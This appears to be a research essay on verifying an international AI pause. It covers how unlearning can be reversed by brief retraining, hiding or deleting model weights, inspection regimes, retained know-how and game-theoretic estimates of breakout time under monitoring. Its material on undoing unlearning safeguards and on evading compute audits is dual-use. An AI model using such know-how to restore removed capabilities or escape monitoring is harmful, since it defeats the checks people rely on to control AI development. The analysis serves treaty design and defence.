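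The researchers then retrained the model on four-fifths of the material it had supposedly forgotten and tested it on the remaining fifth. Its score rose to 54.6 per cent. They had chosen the two parts to overlap as little as possible, so most of the recovered knowledge had probably been in the weights all along.

Xiao and colleagues argue that most unlearning methods mainly change a few dominant patterns in the model's internal activity. Many examples share these patterns, so retraining on some of the material restores them for the rest. Their method targets weaker patterns, which are harder to restore. Combined with two existing techniques, it held the score to 31.6 per cent after retraining, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

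Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found the same weakness in a wider range of methods. One method cut accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71, depending on how strongly the researchers applied it. One round of retraining on that material restored it to about 77. Even unrelated text helped to restore lost abilities, though more slowly. Applying the methods more strongly could make forgetting permanent, but this tended to ruin the model's other abilities as well. The researchers found one case in which the loss seemed both permanent and confined to the chosen subject, a combination they describe as exceptionally hard to achieve.

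The 31.6 per cent result is encouraging, but it comes from a small model and attackers with limited data. A government could retrain for longer with more data. It could also reteach the model the subject from textbooks and its own experts' work, which no unlearning method prevents.

Developers could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach, and the version that best resisted tampering combined strict filtering with additional safeguards. Filtering offers little help with existing models, though, because it requires a new training run. Filtering and unlearning are also better suited to a subject such as virology than to automated AI research, which draws on the same programming and mathematical skills that make a model useful.

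For now, an agreement should treat a model that has undergone unlearning as if it still had the ability that unlearning was meant to remove. The owner may be able to restore that ability with a brief round of training that inspectors would struggle to notice.

### What deletion can still achieve

Deletion takes a model out of ordinary use even if a copy survives. A company that sold access to a model it claimed to have destroyed, or let thousands of employees work with it, would run a serious risk of being reported. Deletion also leaves fewer copies to steal.

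A claim that a model has been deleted is more credible when few copies existed. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. A slow outgoing connection would help, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At one megabyte a second, which is plenty for text, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to transfer. But this security has to be in place before training begins. Barnett warns that weights may already have left by the time surveillance starts.

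Limits on chips would also restrict what a party could do with a hidden copy. LMSYS ran 48 coding sessions at once on eight GB300 processors, with each session producing about 11 tokens, or fragments of words, a second. At that rate, 100,000 automated researchers would need about 17,000 GB300s, which have the computing power of roughly 40,000 H100s. Satellite images usually reveal data centres much smaller than that if nobody has tried to conceal them. Chip limits are therefore much better at preventing large-scale automated research than at stopping someone from asking a hidden model for help with a weapon.

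Governments could tighten the rules for small clusters by limiting their memory. Barnett mentions a memory limit as a defence against training spread across many small sites, but it could also stop those sites from running the largest models. To prevent a site from running a one-terabyte model, the limit would have to be lower than the memory of 16 H100s.

Legal penalties would add to the risk of keeping a copy. A government could make possessing a banned model a serious crime, hold executives personally liable, and reward employees who report violations. These measures should deter companies and individual engineers, but they would do little to deter a government that had ordered the copy kept.

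### Inspections after a declared deletion

None of these measures would let inspectors leave once a party had declared a model deleted. Barnett would want, at a minimum, monitoring of what the developer runs and continued surveillance to ensure that the weights do not leave. Together with Scher and Thiergart's proposals, this suggests five kinds of inspection:

- Inspectors count the chips at declared sites and use cameras to check that none leave.
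- They monitor the work on those chips, either by looking for forbidden uses or by verifying that the chips run only approved models.
- They extend this monitoring to clusters just large enough to run the deleted model, which could mean a few chips.
- They watch for large transfers of data from every site that held the model, including those of cloud providers and partners.
- They interview the engineers who had access to the weights and protect anyone who reports a hidden copy.

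Monitoring how chips are used is the hardest part, because inspectors would have to know every place where the model could be running. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the technical methods they reviewed need years of research and development, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes have strong precedents. Barnett suggests that if states did not trust the technical monitoring, they could give each other full access to the work on their chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the services those chips provide.

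These inspections would have to continue until the agreement ended or public models overtook the deleted one. During a pause, a hidden copy could remain one of the best models in the world for years, whereas it would be out of date within months if developers were still racing.

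## Estimating what retained know-how is worth to a party that breaks out

A party that has given up its chips and deleted its models can rebuild faster than it built the first time because it still has engineers who know what works. Some of what they know is in published papers, and some is in private code, including recipes for choosing and cleaning training data. The rest is experience, such as remembering which ideas failed. Engineers would keep this experience even if an agreement required their company to delete its files.

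### Whether a state can forget how to build a bomb

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could, in a limited sense, be "uninvented", because designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as physics. The physics is public, which is why uninvention is usually thought impossible. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into explicit form, and that perhaps nobody can. Documents and computer files carry explicit knowledge, but people mostly learn tacit knowledge by working alongside someone who has it. If designers stopped work and retired without training successors, their skill would disappear, and a later government would have to reinvent it.

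Part of the two sociologists' evidence was how badly the first bomb designers misjudged the job. They recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the bomb would be too easy to design. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

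Dennis gives later examples in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 such designers. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests fizzled, and one failed to bring down the tower holding the device. Pakistan reportedly received bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, but they seem to have done little to speed up its programme.

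These cases show that documents are not enough, but they are weaker evidence that a state could lose the knowledge for good, since Livermore and Pakistan both went on to build working weapons. Livermore's designers were also trying new designs and unfamiliar materials, which is harder than copying an old bomb. The Soviet Union had plans from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years, but it had to create a nuclear industry in that time. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, though it will cause more early failures, higher costs and delay.

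Skills can also become unnecessary. Dennis notes that copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once required a technician with "golden hands", and laboratories now buy a machine for it. A state that returned to bomb-making after several decades would have better computers and machine tools than the first designers and would know from the start that a bomb was possible.

What a state keeps after giving up a nuclear weapons programme depends on what it had learned. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990 and destroyed the design documents, but it still had its engineers and highly enriched uranium. Libya had tried to buy a complete system from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and had little expertise of its own when it surrendered the equipment in 2003 and 2004. Iran, by contrast, has become so good at installing centrifuges that it could perhaps break out within months of losing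 them all.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system, including its skills, institutions and materials. This unmaking takes a long time if the people who worked in the system move to related civilian work. Dennis points out that American physicists of the 1930s brought skills from amateur radio to the Manhattan Project. Similarly, engineers who spent an AI pause running large, ordinary computing systems would keep many of the skills needed afterwards.

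### How much AI know-how exists as code

AI developers write down more of their work than bomb designers could. A training method ends up as code, which a party can store and run again years later. Much of what developers write down is also public. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the open recipes and data sets published between 2019 and 2025, and were able to reproduce six years of public progress without the people who had made it.

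Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the limit in the November 2025 draft treaty. Larger runs fail in more ways. Patel and Han describe how the adjustments to a model's weights can grow out of control or shrink to almost nothing, and how the chips can run out of memory. Experienced engineers are most useful for dealing with these failures.

Even OpenAI, a leading company, failed to scale up pre-training for about two years before March 2026, according to the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). OpenAI's own measurements fit this account, since they show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI had its old code and many experienced staff throughout but, like Livermore, it was attempting something new. A party that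 only wanted to repeat an old run would probably have less trouble.

The earlier estimate for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents gives a rough upper limit on the value of retained know-how. The project takes one month if the party already knows exactly what to do and four to ten months if it has to repeat all the experiments. Complete know-how therefore saves about three to nine months.

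With a tenth of the chips, everything takes ten times as long, and the same know-how saves roughly three to seven years. The real saving would be smaller, because even a newcomer can copy published results. Good notes and experienced staff are still worth far more to a small covert project than to a government that seizes all the data centres in its country. Inspectors looking for covert projects should pay close attention to where senior engineers go after a laboratory closes.

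### How fast methods improve

Know-how becomes more valuable as methods improve. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012, or fallen by a factor of nearly three each year. The estimate was very uncertain, and the halving time could have been anywhere from 5 to 14 months.

Patel and Han's results imply slower progress. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute their models needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a further factor of 3.7, for a combined gain of 44-fold over six years, or 1.88-fold a year. But the experiment covered only public pre-training methods. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, while many design improvements were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible.

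OpenAI data suggest that progress has recently become much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) measures how well the company's models predict unseen text before any reinforcement learning, using log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. The data cover 13 models released since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits a trend to these data in which log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

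Larger training runs also lower log-perplexity, so this does not mean that the compute needed is falling seven times as fast. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs, an analyst would need to know how much compute each model used. The sample of code was also small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that a change in how the models split up text could have distorted the comparison, though he doubts the acceleration is an artefact.

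gw offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI's president described the March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the company could then use computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the latest slope. On METR's fitted trend, that average is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. But gw's explanation is not entirely reassuring for an arms controller, since it implies that stored research can produce a sudden jump when somebody finally applies it.

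Log-perplexity also leaves out improvements from reinforcement learning, which can be large (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026). None of these measurements gives a reliable current rate for AI development as a whole. Threefold a year is a reasonable working assumption, but the 2026 data give more reason to worry that it is too low than too high.

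### How a frozen FLOP limit weakens

If an agreement caps training runs at C FLOP and methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years a run at the cap can do what would have taken

C × gᵗ

If training efficiency triples each year, a fixed compute cap is effectively 3 times as high after one year, 9 times after two and 27 times after three. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have required 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the agreement began.

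The result is very sensitive to the rate. The first row of the table uses an invented rate for a world in which a research ban works fairly well, and the last row uses a much faster rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective rise in the cap after 3 years | After 5 years | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches a 10²⁶ run at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2.2 times | 3.7 times | 17.5 years |
| 1.88-fold | 6.6 times | 23 times | 7.3 years |
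| 3-fold | 27 times | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | 2 years |

The weakening matters early because the cap is not far below the compute used to train existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could match that model within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit about 15 months after its release.

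Small clusters benefit too. After three years of threefold annual gains, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train a model in under ten weeks that would have taken it five years at signing. To remain as protective, the limit on cluster size would have to fall along with the limit on training.

A frozen cap might weaken more slowly than the table suggests, because some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves only a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who obeyed a low cap would get little from this design, but would get the full gain as soon as they broke the agreement and trained at a larger scale. Breakout time could therefore fall even while the permitted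 models hardly improved.

Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity instead. These would automatically account for better pre-training methods, since a developer that reached the same perplexity with less compute would still hit the limit. Kaplan agrees that perplexity is a useful measure but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could look for better training methods while below the limit. Companies also split text into units differently and train on different data, so their perplexity figures are hard to compare. A perplexity limit would therefore be a useful addition to a FLOP cap, but inspectors could not enforce it by counting chips.

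### When the retained model can do research

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depended on a designer's judgement being impossible to store in a file. Trained AI models partly change that, because a model that has learned to design good experiments keeps the skill in its weights, which a party can copy in minutes instead of training a person for ten years. A breakout estimate therefore depends on how well models can already design experiments.

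Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured one part of it. The test has eight open-ended AI research tasks. In each, the model designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. The coding agent is the same for every model. A session ends when it has used 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours have passed. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

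With a given amount of experimental compute, Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, achieved as much as the experts would have with 2.3 times as much, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per run. In the earlier example, that gain would cut the three to nine months of repeated experiments to between six weeks and four months. Forty hours of H100 time is also very little compute, which an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could supply in two and a half hours. The cluster could not also host the largest models, but a party could run its research model elsewhere, disguised as ordinary use.

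The evidence is still thin. With only eight tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage over experts could be slight. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but performance measured by final scores has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The test also supplies the research problem, which a scientist has to choose in real work.

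Models seem weaker at that choice. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of research but fell far short on concrete approaches. But the test rewards a model for predicting what humans did, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against it.

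Another experiment is closer to the position of a party that has lost its notes. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used unlearning to suppress a model's memory of a standard algorithm, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They then gave the model a programming problem that it could solve fast enough only with that algorithm or an equally good one. The model could run code and get feedback on failed attempts. They tested three models on 20 algorithms, with 128 attempts for each combination at each of three levels of help.

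Without hints, the three models together recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms. The two models trained to reason at length succeeded in about a third of all attempts, and the other model in 7 per cent. The reasoning models found Dijkstra's algorithm in 56 and 88 per cent of attempts, but none of the models found Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices. With a step-by-step explanation in ordinary language, the reasoning models succeeded in nearly three-quarters of attempts, and each recovered all 20 algorithms at least once.

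Those models had 4 to 12 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is hundreds of times as large, and leading models have solved long-open problems in mathematics, so the small models' failures do not establish a limit on what a government's retained model could invent. Their successes may overstate their ability to invent, because unlearning often leaves some of the knowledge behind. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on what these models could invent from nothing. Even without hints, the problem statement specified how efficient the solution had to be, which implied that such a solution existed. Countries that built nuclear weapons after the Manhattan Project likewise knew that it could be done.

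The effect of the hints is more useful for designing an agreement, because a few paragraphs of plain explanation let models succeed where they had failed without them. If a party destroys its training code but keeps a description of how the code worked, a retained model could probably rewrite much of it. Designers should assume that deleting code adds little to breakout time unless the party also loses its notes, its experienced staff and any model able to help them. A pause on new models would at least keep the retained ones from becoming better researchers, which is a reason to begin it early.

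### Banning research, hiding it or publishing it

Governments could try to stop methods from improving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Slowing progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year would keep a cap useful for more than a decade longer, as the table of yearly gains shows.

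A ban would work best against large companies and open publication. It could not reliably stop small groups, since many innovations take only a handful of chips to develop. Inspectors would also have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue, and some work on making AI safer uses the same methods as work on making it more capable. But even an imperfect ban would break up teams and end the training of new specialists. If it lasted ten or twenty years, some tacit skill would fade, as MacKenzie and Spinardi described.

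If research continues, governments have to decide who may see it. Secrecy keeps new methods from covert projects, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking whether the work is safe. A rival cannot tell how efficient the secret methods have become, so its estimate of the other side's breakout time grows less certain every year. Full openness lets covert projects use the new methods, but it also lets outside scientists check the work and both governments calculate breakout time from the same known methods. Companies also gain little by racing to discover something that competitors can copy at once.

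One of the forecasters behind Plan A has put figures on this choice:

| Who can see the research | Progress that covert projects could use | Safety-relevant information available to the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers can read almost all code and methods | 38 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Isolated auditors see everything and release redacted reports | 24 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 7 per cent | 0 per cent |

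These figures are one person's estimates. They assume that half of all progress comes from better methods and data and half from using more compute for training. In the most open version, covert projects get 67 per cent of the progress from methods and data and, through stolen weights, 10 per cent of the progress from compute, or 38 per cent of all progress. If methods and data instead accounted for four-fifths of progress, covert projects would get 56 per cent of the total in the most open version and 11 per cent in the most secret.

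The forecaster's figures for leaked methods (67, 47 and 14 per cent) translate into breakout times. Suppose legal research triples efficiency every year for three years, a 27-fold gain. If a covert project obtained those shares of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, its efficiency would rise about 9-fold, 5-fold or 1.6-fold. A project that would have taken ten years with the old methods would then take about 13 months, two years or six years.

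Openness is therefore dangerous if many chips are hidden and research is moving fast. Plan A would allow it because the scenario also restricts algorithmic progress and keeps nearly all chips monitored. Governments less confident of finding hidden chips could begin with isolated auditors and publish more as their searches improved. They could not safely publish first and restrict later, because nobody can withdraw a method once other people have read it.

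## Recalculating the margin while an agreement is in force

Breakout time can shorten even while every party obeys the rules, because methods improve and parties acquire more chips. If an agreement freezes models or limits training runs but lets the parties keep buying hardware, each of them could complete a forbidden run faster every year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the owner's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has been growing, a year later the same run would take nine days. If methods also became three times as efficient, it would take three days. Inspectors and governments do not speed up at anything like that rate, so a margin that was comfortable at signing can disappear.

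Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how fast this could happen between two countries that agree to pause. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep adding chips. One country is six months ahead of the other. Gan calculates how long the leader would have to react if the follower secretly resumed development, and whether both governments would still pay for enough monitoring to deter it.

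### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The model measures capability on a scale from 0, for AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Suppose the leader halts when it is ahead by a gap of G₀. The follower closes the gap in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at speed a. It also picks up what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. The gap G therefore changes at the rate

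dG/dt = −(a + δG)

and after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower draws level when G reaches zero, which happens after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a.

T* is the number of months the leader stays ahead, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment it stops.

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead in months. Suppose the leader halts 100 units ahead of a follower that has been keeping pace six months behind, which means the follower has been covering 16.7 units a month. If about four-fifths of that comes from diffusion and the other 3.4 units from the follower's own research, u, the initial ratio of the two, is 3.9. The follower covers the first half of the gap in just under four months. The second half takes just over eight, because by the end the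 follower is relying almost entirely on its own research. The six-month lead therefore takes twelve months to close.

However, the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time are both inputs to the model. Gan took them from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The formula shows how much diffusion must contribute for both estimates to hold. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as models improve, diffusion provides 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, and it depends heavily on the assumed lead. With the same twelve-month catch-up time, the simple formula gives 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

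A leader that slows down instead of halting can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibration, this takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute. But at that pace the follower ends up so close behind that the leader has almost no time to respond.

### Why the time to react gets shorter

Under a mutual pause the gap stays fixed as long as both sides comply. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader keeps its lead only if it restarts before the follower draws level. It may restart because it has detected the breach or because the agreed pause has run out, so the condition is

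min(D + ℓ, R) < T_catch,

where D is the detection delay, ℓ the time the leader needs to restart, R the time left in the pause, and T_catch the follower's catch-up time. Except for R, this is the earlier comparison of response time with breakout time, with ℓ covering both the decision and the rebuilding. Gan calls T_catch − ℓ the response window.

The catch-up time, T_catch, falls during the pause because chips accumulate. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. The follower's own research would therefore resume twice as fast after a one-year pause and four times as fast after two years, while diffusion would be no faster. In the simple formula, doubling a, the speed of the follower's own research, cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8, and doubling it again cuts it to about 5. The full model gives 8.61 months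 after a one-year pause and 5.74 after two years.

In Powell's account of commitment problems, a bargain fails because power is about to shift. Here, each side's best model is still the same as on the day of signing, and the only change is that a side that cheated could now advance faster. Governments that compared models would conclude that the balance was stable.

A detection standard that was good enough at the start can therefore fail later. Suppose inspectors commit to detecting any breach within a year. If the follower resumes in month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met their standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

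Hiding the work also becomes easier. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a developer that starts late can repeat the same development path with a smaller share of its chips, because its stock has grown. At full speed, the path takes half of a developer's compute at signing, an eighth a year later, about 6 per cent after 18 months and about 3 per cent after two years. Dean and Larsen hoped to hold the error in their audit of AI companies' compute to about 6 per cent. On these assumptions, a company could hide a full-speed programme within that error after 18 months, even if the audit remained as accurate as on the first day.

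### What deterrence costs and what each side will pay

To find out whether governments would accept the necessary monitoring, Gan gives each country a payoff for each outcome. Both get 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without a timely response gets 3.2, and the one that waited gets 0.6. The payoffs combine the value of survival and strategic control, the cost of development and the chance of catastrophe, which is 10 per cent if nobody advances, 20 per cent if one country does and 40 per cent if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and an equal share of control is worth 2. With a 10 per cent chance of losing both and 0.2 deducted for pausing, a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

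Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the number of findings it would produce per month if there were a breach to find. The chance that a breakout goes unnoticed throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). If the other side notices in time, it restarts, and the cheat gets only the racing payoff. Cheating does not pay as long as

3.2·e^(−mw) + 1.0·(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 0.68, or m ≥ 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore requires more intensive monitoring.

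Monitoring also costs each country 27m. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will spend more than that on monitoring, and m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The required intensity equals this maximum when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

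The table shows the follower's catch-up time, which is also the window if the leader can restart instantly, and what deterrence then costs.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

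Until month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes the critical window, an agreement can exist that both countries would accept and neither would gain by breaking. They may still fail to reach one, because each does best to race if it expects the other to race. By month 24, both would do better to abandon the agreement, since it is worth less to each of them than the 1.00 they would get from racing.

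Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. By then, the 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. At the original cost, each of the first two months that the leader needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months.

Governments could also make the pause more valuable by requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research and having inspectors verify it. A pause would then carry less risk, and a breakout would be less tempting. In Gan's illustration, this extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5, provided that checking the safety research raises monitoring costs by no more than about a quarter.

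Deterrence in this model is weak. At the threshold, a breakout still succeeds 68 per cent of the time, and inspectors would take an average of 31 months to find one that began on the first day of the pause. The cheat is deterred only because it would lose a lot in the other 32 per cent of cases. A government that wanted to stop a breakout would want far better odds than it could get. Even if both countries spent the most they would accept on monitoring, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time. Reducing that to one in ten would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either would pay for.

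### Rivals that are closer together

The main example gives the leader a very large advantage in research. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research moves only as fast as the leader's would with 1.7 per cent of its compute, and the follower depends on diffusion for the rest of its progress. Gan reruns the model with followers that do more of their own research. That research does not slow as the gap closes, and it speeds up as chips accumulate.

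If diffusion provides 41 per cent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 per cent, the initial catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6 months, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion would make up a six-month lag in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, so the two sides could at least begin an agreement.

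If the two countries are equally capable, a country that cheats takes the lead immediately, so how long an agreement can last depends on how large a lead is decisive. If six months of full-speed progress are enough, no agreement works at the original monitoring cost. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes twelve months.

Unequal stakes also affect when the agreement ends. If the leader expects 55 per cent of the control in a race, rather than half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. The main example assumes that the time available to respond to a breakout by the leader stays at 12 months. If that time instead shrinks as chips accumulate, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the agreement again ends at month 12.4.

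### What the dates depend on

Gan says the dates do not estimate how long a treaty would last. The values for survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The critical window comes entirely from those choices. The model also assumes that findings are always true and public, whereas real inspectors would raise false alarms and their governments would argue about them.

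A more serious problem is that the model treats overtaking as decisive. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out all 36 months. But the follower then has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule, passes the follower, and reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Month 18.9 therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for a cyberattack or a new weapon. If the only benefit comes from finishing first, this follower has no reason to break out, and the agreement is safer than the calculation suggests.

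The assumed chance of catastrophe is also much lower than in the scenario behind the calibration. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, and cooperation through the full 36 months reduces this to 2.3 per cent. With those risks, the leader would rather let the follower advance alone than join a race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race more survivable. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can then be sustained only until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so little that cooperation ends at month 0.1.

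In the more dangerous version, the agreement needs some other protection for its first six months. For example, a responder that could disable the rival's data centres would not have to threaten to race.

How fast the window shrinks depends on how fast computing power grows. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last until month 10.9. Epoch AI estimates that compute worldwide doubles every seven months, which is close to Gan's assumption. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, it estimates that OpenAI's computing stock grows only 2.2-fold a year, doubling every ten or eleven months, and expects each further tenfold increase in scale to lengthen lead times by about a year. At OpenAI's rate, the simple formula gives about month 29 instead of month 17 as the date when the critical window is reached. By contrast, doubling the time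 that full-speed development takes from one end of the scale to the other moves the date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

The model's conclusion that breakout time shrinks is much more secure than the date it gives. Any pause that lets chips accumulate will shorten the time a cheating party needs, whatever the payoffs. Methods that researchers discover during the pause, which the model leaves out, would shorten it further.

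### The compute overhang

Chips and unused methods that accumulate during a pause form a compute overhang, which developers could use all at once if the pause ended. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 essay by Tom Davidson, calculates how large the overhang could become under the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The plan would halt most progress in methods from about 2030 but let the stock of chips grow roughly fivefold a year until 2033, and more slowly after 2034. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and about 10,000-fold by 2040.

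The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, after a hundredfold increase in compute, the explosion would be about 25 (5²) times as fast. By 2040 the increase would be 10,000-fold and the explosion about 625 (5⁴) times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

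These figures are sensitive to the factor of five. With Gan's square-root rule, ten times the compute gives only about 3.2 times the speed, so the year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040. The two rules' results differ by a factor of six by 2040, but either period would end before most governments had decided how to respond.

One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that compute cannot shorten every step, such as a week's wait for the result of a trial. This is a good reason to doubt the one-day figure. If a tenth of the original year was spent on such waiting, the explosion would take at least five weeks however many chips were available. But five weeks is hardly better than a day for an agreement that relies on sanctions or on catching up.

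Davidson identifies two further problems. Plan A would make all research public, including methods too dangerous to use, so a party that broke the agreement could adopt those methods almost immediately. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to start first out of worry that another might.

The build-up would also narrow the gap between the two main rivals. Under Plan A, China would have about 20 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States 35 per cent. If China were six months behind and relied entirely on its own research, Gan's formula would give a catch-up time of less than six months even at the start of a pause. With all methods public, the lag would probably be shorter. Plan A would therefore move the parties away from the main example and towards the cases where Gan finds an agreement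 hardest to sustain.

The AI Futures Project replies that more compute makes safer methods practical. Some efficient designs might let a model reason in streams of numbers that people cannot read. With plenty of chips, the parties could ban those designs and reach the same capability with less efficient models that reason in ordinary text. The group calls the extra compute a "safety tax" and suggests that companies might accept safer methods that are ten times less efficient. Extra chips could also run more AI systems that do safety research. Inspectors can guard chips, whereas more efficient methods leak to covert projects.

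The benefit is real, and Davidson accepts that progress through more chips is probably safer than progress through new methods. But the overhang is still just as large. A party working under a tenfold safety tax can drop it on the day it breaks the agreement, and then has ten times as much effective compute for the forbidden work. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the accumulated chips could leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down. To prevent this, it relies on mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the other's chips.

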